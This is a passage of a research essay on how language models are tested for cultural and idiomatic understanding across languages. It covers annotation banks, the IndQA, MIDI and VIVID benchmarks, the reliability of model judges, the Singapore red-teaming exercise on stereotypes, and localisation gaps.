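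Other researchers keep the disagreement between annotators. For *SCRum-9*, Li, Vasilakes and colleagues had at least two native speakers per language label how 7,516 tweets in nine languages respond to rumours. They recorded how confident the annotators were and how much they disagreed with each other and with their own other labels. LREC's *The Information Disorder Workshop* also lists the cultural sources of subjective judgement as a research topic. An example bank could store two competing rationales and tell the model that local readers are split. Kianimoghadam Jouneghani decided against this because the bank is meant to give the model a stable reference.

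Experts can also agree because they share a political outlook. Two Iranian journalists in exile might quickly agree on a reading that many people in Tehran would reject. The proposal includes some protection against this, such as rotating the reviewers, checking their agreement regularly and letting nobody add an example alone. Rotation only helps if the new reviewers have a different outlook.

### Finding the right examples

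Each entry in the bank contains a news item with its marked passage, severity grade, rationale and some background data. When a new article arrives, the system finds the most similar entries in the same language and adds them to the prompt as worked examples.

To measure similarity, a separate model converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The system then calculates the cosine similarity between the new article *x* and each stored item *e*:

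sim(*x*, *e*) = *f*(*x*) · *f*(*e*) ÷ (‖*f*(*x*)‖ × ‖*f*(*e*)‖)

Here *f*(*x*) and *f*(*e*) are the two embeddings. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and the double bars mean the length of an embedding pictured as an arrow. If the embeddings were (3, 4) and (4, 3), the similarity would be (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The maximum is 1, when both arrows point the same way. Real embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers. The system ranks the entries by this score and uses the top few, whatever their severity grades, because the new article's grade isn't known yet.

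Texts on the same subject tend to have similar embeddings even when their framing differs. An article that blames sanctions for every economic problem would probably have an embedding close to that of a careful report on what sanctions have cost. This is useful if the bank contains both kinds, since the model can compare them. If the bank contains mostly scapegoating articles, the model may learn to flag any article about sanctions.

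The bank has no quotas to prevent that. If 80% of its Farsi entries were problematic and the search ignored grades, three retrieved examples would all be problematic about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Kianimoghadam Jouneghani would consider rebalancing the examples only if such a skew appeared in the results.

### Four prompts to compare

The planned pilot tests the same two models as InDor, on Farsi and Italian news, with four kinds of prompt.

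| Prompt | Language of the instructions | Solved examples |
|---|---|---|
| B0 | Farsi or Italian | None |
| B1 | Farsi or Italian | Fixed, in the language of the article |
| A1 | Farsi or Italian | Retrieved for each article, in its language |
| M1 | English | The same retrieved examples as A1 |

B1 and A1 differ only in their examples, so comparing them shows the effect of retrieval. Comparing A1 with M1 shows the effect of the language used for the instructions. Kianimoghadam Jouneghani expects M1 to do best, on the theory that models reason more reliably from English instructions while the local examples supply the cultural context.

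Even comparing B1 with A1 leaves some doubt, because the retrieved examples might help by resembling the article or just by being better written than the fixed ones. A fifth prompt with random examples from the bank would separate these explanations.

A bigger difficulty is that the human evaluators compare only the static baseline (B1) with the full adaptive method (M1), which differ in both their examples and the language of their instructions. If native speakers prefer M1's rationales, their ratings won't show which change was responsible. The automatic scores cover all four prompts, but they measure cultural understanding only indirectly, by similarity to what annotators wrote.

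### What 200 articles can and can't show

The pilot fills the bank with existing InDor annotations instead of expert corrections and leaves the review procedure for later. A success would therefore show that retrieved examples help, but not that expert corrections do.

An automatic procedure cleans the annotations first. It discards incomplete records and every article that one annotator called problematic and another did not. If the annotators agree that an article is problematic but differ on the grade, passage or reason, the procedure keeps the annotation with the longest rationale.

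Kianimoghadam Jouneghani acknowledges that length is not a direct measure of quality, and defends the rule as transparent and likely to favour fuller explanations. But the rule also lets the annotator who writes the most set the grade. If two people call an article "highly" problematic in five words each and a third calls it "slightly" problematic in thirty, "slightly" becomes the correct answer. This cleaning happens before the data is split into bank and test set, so it affects both. The pilot scores a model's rationales by their similarity to the ones that were kept, so a model could also gain marks by copying the long-winded style of its examples.

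Cleaning removes disagreements between annotators, but it can leave mistakes in place. If only one person labelled an article and misread it as badly as the annotator misread the Dengvaxia report, the label would pass every check. The system could then offer that label as guidance on the next article about vaccine safety.

Five native speakers of each language will rate the rationales. Each gets 20 articles that no other rater sees, for a total of 100 per language and 200 overall. For each article, the rater reads two rationales in random order, without knowing which prompt produced which, and scores both from 1 to 4. Raters judge whether each rationale is grounded in the text, captures the manipulative framing that matters locally and avoids generic assumptions. The paired design is sensible because a harsh rater will be harsh on both rationales.

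Researchers can't measure how much raters agree if only one rater judges each article. Suppose five raters judge 20 Farsi articles each and prefer the adaptive rationale for 60 of the 100. All five may mildly prefer it, or four may have chosen it for half of their 80 articles while the fifth chose it for all 20. Separate totals for each rater would reveal the second pattern, but not whether the fifth rater had unusual taste or was given articles for which the adaptive rationale was clearly better.

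Each rater could judge 15 articles that no one else rates and five that all the raters share, which would keep the workload at 20. The pilot would cover 80 articles per language instead of 100, but it would give at least a rough measure of how much the raters agree.

The ratings also reveal little about false alarms. In the stored examples shown to the model, harmless articles have an empty passage and an empty rationale, so a person may have nothing to rate. Only the automatic scores for severity and marked passages would show that a prompt made the model too quick to flag harmless articles.

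Finally, the pilot checks whether the gap between groups shrinks, using Δ = |F1 for group A − F1 for group B|. If InDor's alignment scores were F1 scores, the gap between Farsi and Italian speakers would be 0.11. Either better agreement with Italian speakers or worse agreement with Farsi speakers would reduce it, so a smaller gap is an improvement only if neither group's score has fallen.

### What fact-checkers know

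Fact-checkers work daily on the stories that a language model is supposed to recognise. In *When Fact-Checking Is Not WEIRD*, Vinhas and Bastos (2023) interviewed 37 fact-checkers from 35 organisations in 27 countries across Africa, Asia, Latin America and Eastern Europe. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Several of the answers bear directly on how to evaluate language models, although the interviews took place in 2021, before the chatbot boom, and were not part of such an evaluation.

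Most of the organisations use Wardle and Derakhshan's categories, but the terms don't always translate. A director in Latin America said that in some political cultures the Spanish word for disinformation also means an absence of information. A fact-checker in Asia reported that people there use "disinformation" for false content and "propaganda" for content that someone keeps repeating, regardless of the formal definitions. An African organisation worked with linguists to find acceptable terms in several languages for seven types of false or misleading content.

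This complicates the pilot's test of instruction language. If M1 beats A1, the reason may be that English instructions help the model reason, or that a key term in the Farsi or Italian instructions means something slightly different from its English counterpart. A second translation by someone else would be an easy way to check.

Some fact-checkers also sort claims by the harm they could do to individuals, social cohesion or political stability, and avoid judging the intent of whoever spread them. They consider guessing at motives pointless, and dangerous where a dispute over religion or identity could turn violent. In Asia, some use the term "communal misinformation" for falsehoods that target people for their religion or caste. To judge that harm, a reviewer needs to know about local tensions that may not appear in the text.

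Narratives also cross languages. An editor in Asia described working with colleagues in neighbouring countries on "different languages, but the same narratives", and an Eastern European fact-checker said that local pro-Russian politicians translate stories from Russian propaganda. Kianimoghadam Jouneghani's system retrieves examples only in the new article's language, so it could miss a close match in Russian when an Italian outlet picks up a Russian story for the first time.

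The fact-checkers hear about many false claims from the public. One organisation in Asia runs 15 WhatsApp groups of about 2,000 members each, and another gets half of what it checks from followers' requests. A radio programme in Africa asks listeners to send in claims they doubt. Ronzani argues that a WhatsApp group of fishermen or a refugee camp deserves as much attention as the online settings that researchers usually study. Datasets of published news articles contain little of what circulates in such places, so a model could do well on these datasets and still fail on the rumours that worry people most.

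Fact-checkers are not neutral, and some work under heavy pressure. A media outlet was suing one organisation that had tried to correct its report, and other fact-checkers operate from abroad to avoid censorship. Vinhas and Bastos contacted 101 organisations, but only 35 replied, and the interviews were in English, Portuguese and Spanish. Their study is good evidence of the problems fact-checkers face, but it can't show how common each problem is.

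### Provoking the failure

Unlike reviewers of news rationales, who wait for a model to make a mistake, red teamers try to cause one. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the auditing firm Humane Intelligence organised a red-teaming exercise. According to Singapore AI Safety Institute's *IMDA’s AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), more than 350 participants in nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes, in English and regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* explains that IMDA involved so many countries because no single organisation can test all of these languages and cultures.

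Singapore Law Watch's *Landmark Singapore study flags racial, cultural, gender biases in AI models* reports that the participants got the models to give racially and culturally offensive answers in English and in eight Asian languages, including Hindi, Chinese and Malay. The exercise also covered age, gender and socio-economic bias.

A successful attack proves that a model can fail in a certain way, but not how often ordinary users would see the failure, because success depends on how hard the attackers tried and what they thought of trying. The exercise also tested the models' own output, not what they detect in other people's texts.

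Someone also has to decide whether an answer is offensive. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* has separate instructions for red teamers and annotators, which suggests that red teamers did not make the final decision on whether their own attacks had succeeded. This is a useful safeguard because a red teamer who has been trying to provoke a stereotype has a motive to find one.

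Local participants were not necessarily specialists in culture. According to the University of Tokyo (2024), the six who travelled from Japan to Singapore came from two universities, a language-model research centre, the national AI safety institute and a deep-learning association. Familiarity with Japanese society may be enough to recognise a common stereotype, but it may not be enough to recognise a coded word or an allusion to a 1970s political scandal.

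The exercise can't show whether models have since improved, because the next one had a different subject. In IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries looked for data leaks in AI applications.

### Questions that OpenAI's models failed

OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) announces a test of Indian languages and culture, with questions written by 261 experts based in India, including journalists, linguists and scholars. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Unveils IndQA to Test AI Reasoning in Indian Languages* explains that each question comes in an Indian language, with an English translation so that others can check it. The experts also wrote an ideal answer and grading criteria for each question.

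Scoring answers against several criteria suits questions about cultural meaning better than offering a single correct option. For a question about a mocking proverb, an expert could require the answer to explain the image, identify the mockery and say who might use the proverb about whom. A model that explained the image but mistook the proverb for friendly advice would get partial credit, and the criteria it failed would show what it had missed.

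OpenAI tested IndQA's draft questions on its strongest models at the time, including GPT-4o and o3, and kept only the questions that most of those models failed. This leaves room for later models to improve, but it means that a low score does not measure how well a model handles Indian culture in general.

Selecting questions that a model failed can also make its score rise on a retest, even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model gets half of a set of questions right, but which half varies randomly with each attempt. If we keep only the questions it failed and ask them again, it will get about half right without having learned anything. Requiring several models to fail each question reduces this effect but does not remove it.

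OpenAI warns against using IndQA to rank languages, because each language has different questions. Comparisons with other companies' models are also risky. The filter kept only the questions that OpenAI's models couldn't answer, so a rival model that makes different mistakes has an advantage.

IndQA contains only questions that strong models had already failed. InDor's pilot has the opposite bias. It drops the articles annotators disagreed on most, which probably makes the test easier than everyday news.

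### Which expert for which failure?

A native speaker from the right place can usually catch a misread idiom or a missed taunt, and professional credentials add little to that ability. Many Spanish speakers from Madrid could miss the joke about the Colombian football club, while an ordinary fan in Montería, the club's home city, would probably get it at once.

Identifying tropes and political narratives more often takes a subject expert. Mustafa and colleagues, for example, relied on annotators with knowledge of Islam to sort anti-Muslim posts by trope. But the law students who labelled posts about Gaza agreed only about 70% of the time on what was propaganda, so one specialist's judgment should not settle a disputed case.

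Fact-checkers can say whether an event happened and whether the same story has appeared before. Checking claims, their usual method, is less helpful when every sentence in an article is accurate but the article misleads by omission. Their memory of earlier stories is most valuable in these cases, because it lets them recognise a narrative that a reader of one article would miss.

The Dengvaxia report would benefit from all three. A fact-checker could quickly confirm that the regulator had suspended the vaccine. A Filipino reader might notice that the article says the vaccination programme put children's lives "at risk", and know how inflammatory that sounded at the time. A specialist in Philippine health policy could judge whether the phrase was fair, given the manufacturer's warning. The specialist would also know that the scandal later damaged public confidence in other vaccines, so the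 InDor annotator's worry had some basis even though the grade was wrong.

IndQA's mix of journalists, linguists and scholars comes closest to combining these kinds of knowledge, but experts still have to review a model's rationales to find out whether it applies its knowledge to a news story.

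## How far can the test results be trusted?

Two tests from 2026 give opposite impressions of how well models understand Vietnamese idioms. In MIDI's comparison of models with native speakers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the open model Gemma-3 27B answered every Vietnamese question correctly, as the speakers did. In VIVID, where models explain Vietnamese sayings in their own words, no model averaged more than 2.60 marks out of 5. When models were given no solved examples, GPT-4o did best, with an average of 2.46.

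Most of the gap seems to come from which sayings each test included and how its questions were posed. VIVID's grading may also have widened it.

### A perfect score on ten idioms

MIDI's human comparison used a random tenth of the idioms, or about ten for Vietnamese. A model that misreads 26% of such idioms would still have about a 5% chance of getting all ten right (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95% standard, a perfect score therefore rules out only error rates above about 26%. Each idiom appears in both a sentence and a dialogue, but the second question adds little because a model that gets one right will usually get the other right too.

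Sample size does not explain the gap with VIVID for Vietnamese. Almheiri and colleagues tested the models on the full set of 100 idioms, using 200 questions. Gemini and Gemma-3 got 197 right (98.5%) and GPT-5.2 got 194 (97.0%). Small samples were less reliable in other languages. In Minangkabau, Gemma-3 scored 63% on the sample but 49% on the full set.

### Easy questions or obscure sayings?

None of MIDI's Vietnamese idioms has a literal use, so models never have to set aside the figurative meaning, which is where strong models usually fail. This explains why Vietnamese scores look so high compared with those for other languages in MIDI. On figurative uses alone, Gemini did just as well in Chinese, Japanese and Russian (98.6%).

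About a sixth of VIVID's sayings have no figurative meaning, but they explain little of the gap with VIVID. Without them, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average would rise only from 2.29 to about 2.41, and GPT-4o's would stay at about 2.47.

Archaic vocabulary, another possible cause of low scores, accounts for very little. Do and colleagues took their sayings from dictionaries and labelled 46% of them as containing rare or archaic words. We calculated the averages for the rest from the published figures. GPT-4o scored about 2.57 on sayings without such words, against 2.33 on those with them. Gemini scored about 2.28, against 2.30.

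A saying can be obscure even when every word in it is familiar. MIDI's collectors chose idioms that native speakers commonly use, while one of VIVID's two dictionaries also records regional variants. VIVID doesn't measure how many of its sayings ordinary Vietnamese speakers know. Its published "human baseline" of 3.47 is the average mark people gave GPT-4o's explanations, not a score for explanations written by people.

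The form of the question also matters. One MIDI item uses *bắt cá hai tay*, literally "to catch fish with both hands", in a dialogue about a man who is courting two classmates at once and can't choose between them. The answer options are a talent for catching fish, a hard worker who does many things at once, catching two fish at the same time, and a cunning person who wants to have several things. Someone who didn't know the idiom could probably pick the last one. In VIVID, the model sees only the saying and has to produce the meaning.

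Context of this kind can help a weak model a lot. In one of the MIDI team's experiments, Llama-3.1 8B identified 67% of the Vietnamese idioms without context and 97% in dialogues. The strongest models depended less on context. Without it, Gemini 2.5 Pro still chose the right meaning for 97.7% of idioms in the medium-resource languages, a group that includes Vietnamese. The four answer options and the more familiar idioms probably affect these models' scores more than the dialogue does.

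The age of the models is a weaker explanation, though we can't rule it out because the two tests have no model in common. Gemma-3 and even the 2024 Llama model did very well on MIDI's Vietnamese dialogues, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is at least as capable, struggled with VIVID.

Do and colleagues asked for free explanations because models can sometimes answer multiple-choice questions from superficial patterns. Almheiri and colleagues used multiple choice to make controlled comparisons between languages, but acknowledge that it can't fully capture open-ended interpretation. To separate the remaining causes, a researcher could have the same model explain MIDI's idioms freely and answer multiple-choice questions about VIVID's. If it explained MIDI's idioms well, the obscurity of VIVID's sayings would be the main cause.

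### Did VIVID grade too harshly?

VIVID's scores also depend on GPT-4.1, which graded the explanations. Do and colleagues compared its grades with those of two native speakers on GPT-4o's explanations of 200 sayings. They tried four grading prompts and kept the one whose grades best matched the native speakers', with a kappa of 0.792. The other three had kappas between 0.774 and 0.786, so the choice of prompt made little difference.

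A kappa of 0.792 indicates good agreement. GPT-4.1 had a big advantage as a judge because its prompt included the dictionary's explanation, so it didn't need to know the saying itself. But it graded similarity to that explanation, so a model could lose marks for a valid meaning that the dictionary leaves out. The models also had to fit their answers into 150 tokens (word pieces), though their prompt asked for a brief explanation anyway.

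Do and colleagues describe the agreement between the two native speakers as strong but give no figure, so we can't tell whether the judge agreed with them as well as they agreed with each other. They also write that each person graded 150 sayings, 50 of which both graded, which would make 250 sayings, not 200. The two speakers graded only GPT-4o's answers, and the judge, GPT-4.1, comes from the same company. If the judge favours the style of OpenAI's models, that could have helped GPT-4o beat Gemini in the runs without examples.

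The biggest puzzle is that GPT-4o's explanations got a much higher average mark on the 200 sayings than on the full set. GPT-4.1 gave them 3.49 out of 5 on the 200 sayings, close to the 3.47 that people gave, but 2.46 on the full set. Even if marks varied as widely as the 0-to-5 scale allows, the average for 200 random sayings would typically be off by less than 0.18, so chance doesn't explain a difference of a whole point. Do and colleagues don't give a reason for it. If the higher figure is closer to the truth, GPT-4o earned about 70% of the marks rather than 49%, and the contradiction with MIDI is much smaller.

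### Model judges in less common languages

Model judges are popular because native speakers are expensive and hard to find for many languages. For the same reason, researchers often can't check them. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) surveys 33 papers that used model judges in multilingual or low-resource settings. Eight didn't directly check the judge, including three that graded low-resource languages. Some of the others checked it only in English, where a check was least needed. Fifteen of the 33 relied on a single family of models.

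LLM judges do well in some settings. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), two judges agreed with people on whether an answer was right about as often as people agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 against 0.80. But they rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5% of those that matched it. The judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors, so adding a second judge would catch only some of them. Their disagreements did help identify answers that people also disagreed about. People disagreed on 27% of the answers that divided the judges, more than eight times the rate for the rest.

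A model used as a judge can agree closely with a human on one criterion and hardly at all on another. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) compares Gemini 2.0 Flash, acting as the judge, with a human annotator on 1,238 answers. Weighted kappa, which treats near misses as partial agreement, was 0.833 on one criterion but about 0.1 on two others. On a fourth, the judge ranked the answers much as the annotator did (a correlation of 0.88) but gave about twice as many marks on average, a difference the correlation doesn't show. Because the study used only one annotator, it can't show how closely two Igbo speakers would have agreed.

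The pattern was similar in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. According to *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026), judges' scores correlated moderately with native speakers' scores on grammar (0.46), but not significantly on overall correctness (0.16). On overall correctness, the judges ranked a model based on the old GPT-2 above YandexGPT-5-Lite-8B, while native speakers preferred the Yandex model.

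Newer judges have not removed these differences between languages. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared ratings of AI-generated stories by members of five African communities with ratings by five models, including GPT-5.5. The models' scores correlated strongly with those of Luo raters (0.82 to 0.89) but not significantly with those of AmaXhosa raters. Stories for the Xichangana community averaged 60 to 69 points from the models and 24.5 from the community's own members.

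Subtracting a fixed amount would not correct such scores, because model judges can also score too low. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers of ten African languages mostly gave tutoring answers higher marks than GPT-5.2 did. In *DIWALI* (2025), by contrast, small models rated texts adapted for India as more culturally relevant than people did.

Scores from the same judge may not be comparable across languages either. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five models in 25 languages and found an average kappa of only about 0.3 between a model's judgements in different languages. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages. Neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved consistency, but combining several judges did.

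The language of the judge's instructions can also affect its scores. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had four open models grade texts in 27 languages from 1 to 5. People had written most of the texts as reference answers, so a good judge should have rated them highly in every language. When the researchers translated the English instructions into the language of the text, Gemma 3's average score rose by 0.83 points, while the average for Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, fell by 0.32. In Persian, Gemma's average rose by 1.25 and Aya's fell by 1.19.

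Part of Gemma's rise comes from the unusually low scores it gave with the plain English prompt. It gave more normal scores with every other kind of prompt. Also, native speakers checked the translated instructions in only some languages. The results still show that a prompt that suits one judge may not suit another.

These findings matter more for some tests than for others. Multiple-choice tests such as MIDI don't need a judge. The Moroccan translation benchmark uses one, but its team checked it on several hundred translations. The study of Iranian politeness checked its judge on only 50 replies and found three disagreements. By the same reasoning as for the ten Vietnamese idioms, that judge could disagree with people on up to about 15% of replies.

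### When the format changes the answer

Tests of a model's cultural values are especially sensitive to format. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the surveys. A model could seem closer to a different country just because "very important" came last instead of first.

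The researchers also asked models to rate cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite cultural values. Having a model explain its reasoning before rating the letters had an effect of 0.77 (on a scale from −1 to 1) when they differed in long-term or short-term outlook, but almost none (0.015) when they differed in attitudes to hierarchy. A test that used only the hierarchy letters would have made the models look stable.

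Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell's clearest example is their test of a claim by Mazeika and colleagues that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries. Its answers produced a ranking when it had to favour one side, but it chose "no preference" every time when they added a neutral option. The ranking therefore depends on the format. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o has no preference, because a model trained to avoid offensive statements would choose the neutral answer even if it had one.

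Another of their results is less convincing. When they told models to answer as people from a particular country would, the models' answers were still much further from those of real populations than the populations were from each other. But a national average smooths out individual differences, so a real Nigerian's answers might also be further from the Nigerian average than the Brazilian average is.

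*Randomness, Not Representation* names four groups of researchers, including Mazeika's, who argue that the tests' assumptions can hold in narrow cases, and it does not conclude that such tests are fundamentally invalid. Some builders of value tests have also tried to improve their measures. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports that models gave similar answers, near the middle of the scale, whichever country they were meant to represent. Such a model will seem well aligned with any country whose real values are moderate. The paper therefore proposes a score that also considers how far the model's answers for a country differ from the global average. This addresses bland answers, but not the effect of reordering the options.

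Questions about idioms have right answers, so they should be less sensitive to format than questions about values, but format can still affect the results. The unexplained jump in Llama-3.1 8B's scores between MIDI's two experiments is especially clear in Vietnamese, where it got 23.0% of all 200 questions right in the main results but 97 of the 100 dialogues right in the other experiment. Qwen-3 30B also scored exactly 23.0% in the main results, which suggests that both models chose one answer letter for almost every question. The low score therefore doesn't measure Llama's knowledge of Vietnamese.

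### How old are the models?

By December 2026, the strongest public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. Most published tests of cultural understanding used models from one to two years earlier.

| Test | Newest model tested | Released | Age in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idioms in 18 languages (MIDI) | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 12 months |
| Immigration headlines | GPT-5 mini | August 2025 | 16 months |
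| Vietnamese sayings (VIVID) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 18 months |
| Survey of cultural values | Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 22 months |
| Iranian ritual politeness | DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 24 months |

Some tests are more current. The Moroccan benchmark includes Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, and NPR put questions to commercial chatbots that July. Other recent models appear in this research as graders or labellers. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash labelled phrases in which models accept or challenge factual errors. Its agreement with native speakers was moderate to high, but lower than the native speakers' agreement with each other, which had a kappa of at least 0.80. The native speakers were correcting existing labels, which may have made them agree more.

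Newer models probably know more idioms, so the lowest knowledge scores are the most likely to be out of date. Skill in using idioms may improve more slowly. Claude Sonnet 4 was slightly better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at recognising what Egyptian idioms mean, but slightly worse at fitting them into sentences. GPT-5.5 was no better than the other judges at predicting how AmaXhosa readers would rate a story.

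Repeating the old tests on new models would help, but the MIDI and VIVID teams have both put their data online, so later models may have seen the answers in training. A fair retest needs some new, unpublished items.

### What a sound test reports

- The exact version of each model, the date of the test, and the full prompt and its language.
- The number of items in each language, with a margin of error for each score.
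- Separate scores for figurative and literal uses, and the score that a model would get by guessing or always giving the same answer.
- How well native speakers do on the same items, how often they agree, and how many of them know the expressions.
- Results with the options in a different order and with at least one other wording, which the researchers chose before seeing any scores.
- For a model judge, its agreement with native speakers in every language and on every criterion, along with the average marks that each gave.
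- Results from a second judge made by a different company.

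## Why do models miss these meanings?

A model can miss a local meaning because it never learned that meaning, or because it did but answers from another culture's point of view. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that both happen. Naming the country in the prompt corrects many mistakes about everyday facts and customs, so models often fail to use what they have learned. Many other mistakes remain, and none of these experiments covers mockery or propaganda.

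A model can miss a meaning because it never learned it or because it doesn't apply what it learned, and the two failures may need different fixes. More Danish text might teach a model that *sejle* can describe a messy house, but would do little for a model that already knows this and doesn't apply it. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out that the usual remedies, such as prompting, don't reveal whether a model lacks the knowledge or the knowledge is poorly elicited.

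Naming the country in the prompt should be enough to correct a model that has the knowledge but defaults to the wrong country. It should not help a model that lacks the knowledge, because the word "Denmark" carries no information about messy houses.

However, a negative result is hard to interpret, because the model may still have the relevant knowledge. Answers in Persian showed that the larger models tested on Iranian politeness had learned the custom, but naming Iran in an English prompt made almost no difference.

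### The explicit–implicit localisation gap

When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered orange. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it correctly said green. Veselovsky and colleagues use this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* to introduce the explicit–implicit localisation gap:

gap = P(local answer | English question, country named) − P(local answer | translated question, no country named)

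The study tested seven models from 2024 in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Each question had an American answer and a local one, and the explicit version added a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". The gap between the versions with and without this sentence was usually above 10 points and reached 68 for Aya 8B, a multilingual model, in Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 22 points for Gemma 2 27B and 35 for Gemma 2 9B, and 20 for Llama 3.1 70B and 37 for Llama 3.1 8B.

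The formula changes two things at once, the language and the mention of the country. A model that reads Bengali poorly will therefore have a large gap even if it makes no cultural mistake.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the question. These figures come from a further experiment with Gemma 2 9B.

| Local answers (%) | Language only | Country named | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 62 | 88 | 26 |
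| French | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Russian | 55 | 86 | 31 |
| Turkish | 56 | 91 | 35 |
| **By question:** user's likely city | 43 | 100 | 57 |
| User's likely name | 61 | 91 | 30 |
| Food, traditions and laws | 56 | 79 | 23 |
| CulturalBench, an existing culture quiz | 75 | 86 | 11 |

In the city questions, the model has to say whether the user is more likely to live in, for example, Chicago or Istanbul. Once the user has mentioned living in Turkey, this is a simple geography question. Without that information, a model can reasonably decline to guess, and GPT-4o declined 64% of the time. CulturalBench is closer to what people mean by cultural understanding, and the gap there is much smaller.

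With only two options, a model could also succeed by rejecting the American one. Veselovsky and colleagues tested for this by offering five options, each from a different country, so that guessing would be right 20% of the time. Gemma gave the local answer 23% to 42% of the time when the prompt's language was the only clue to the country. When the prompt named the country, it did so 84% to 91% of the time, so it must have been able to tell the countries apart.

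Adding even one local word, such as "baklava" or "lira", to the start of the prompt greatly reduced the gap. Real conversations often contain such hints, so users may get better answers than the models gave to questions without them.

When prompts named the country, models wrote more stereotyped stories, recipes and other short texts, as judged by GPT-4o. The texts also became more alike, except for GPT-4o's, whose similarity hardly changed.

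### Changing the model from the inside

Veselovsky and colleagues then looked for the layers in Gemma 2 9B where an answer becomes local. They copied activations from a prompt that produced a local answer into the model's processing of a second prompt that didn't. Copying them at roughly layers 23 to 30 switched the second prompt's answer to the local one, whether the first prompt had named the country or only used its language.

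They also computed a steering vector, as the MIDI team did for idioms, but from prompts with and without a country named. Adding it raised the share of local answers from 43% to 80% on questions about cities and from 61% to 74% on questions about names. A vector computed from the name questions alone also helped with cities, so it probably carries a general signal to answer locally rather than facts about names. On CulturalBench, however, steering added only about two points.

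Some of the steered answers were only roughly local. Asked in English for a traditional dance and steered towards Turkey, Gemma described the *dabke*, which it placed in Lebanon, Syria, Jordan and Palestine. Steered towards Bangladesh, it chose *bharatanatyam*, from Tamil Nadu in southern India. These are single examples, but in both the model avoided its American default and still chose a dance from the wrong country.

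### What naming the country leaves unsolved

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger test, gives a better idea of how much each explanation accounts for. The team wrote 9,261 everyday situations based on published descriptions of customs in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the host should put it aside to open later. Three open models gave advice in their own words, and two other models judged whether the advice fitted the custom.

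| Advice that fits the custom (%) | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation only | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| Country named | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| Country named and custom stated | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |

Naming the country added 15 to 23 points, which is the gain that wrong selection explains best. Stating the custom added another 21 to 34 points. Missing knowledge explains at most this second gain, because a model may have learned a custom and still not recall it from the country's name. With the country named, the same models picked the right behaviour from two options 76% to 87% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

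Models can also have the right knowledge but fail to use it. When the prompt named Indonesia but falsely stated that people there open gifts at once, the models usually answered as if this were true. Arif and colleagues took situations that Llama had answered correctly from the country alone and added a false custom to the prompt. Llama then answered only 26% of them correctly. When the researchers blocked the model from reading the false sentence while it answered, accuracy rose to 89%. In situations that Llama had originally answered wrongly, the same intervention raised accuracy only from 7% to 14%. So the false statement had overridden the knowledge without erasing it. A slanted news article also makes claims about the society it describes, so a model grading one could be misled in the same way, but the study didn't test this.

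Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found a similar failure with units of measurement. Given one or two hints, such as a French shop's web address, models could nearly always identify the user's country. They were much less likely to use that country's units or currency unless the prompt told them to work out the user's background first. The exception was Llama 3.2, which often chose the wrong units even when the user had named the country, so it may not have learned which units are used there.

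Naming the country doesn't always help. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), naming the country did not improve the automatic score for meaning in any of five models. That experiment had only 14 cases, with one answer per model for each version of the prompt, and used a different kind of task.

### Which country do models assume?

Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, asked 32 models 44 questions whose answers depend on the country, such as "What is the emergency phone number?" They asked in 12 languages and never named a country. Outside English, 50% of the responses included the American answer. The expected figure was 26%, because some countries share an answer with the United States, such as Indonesia, where the drinking age is also 21. The difference, which the paper calls global bias, ranged from about zero for Falcon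 3 to 42 percentage points for Grok 4.

Most of these responses did not replace the local fact. In 17.5% of all responses, the model gave a correct local answer and added the American one. In 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of a local one. In another 8.7%, it preferred an answer valid in the United States and in only some of the countries that share the language. For instance, when asked in Spanish for an emergency number, it might give 911, which works in Mexico but not in Spain.

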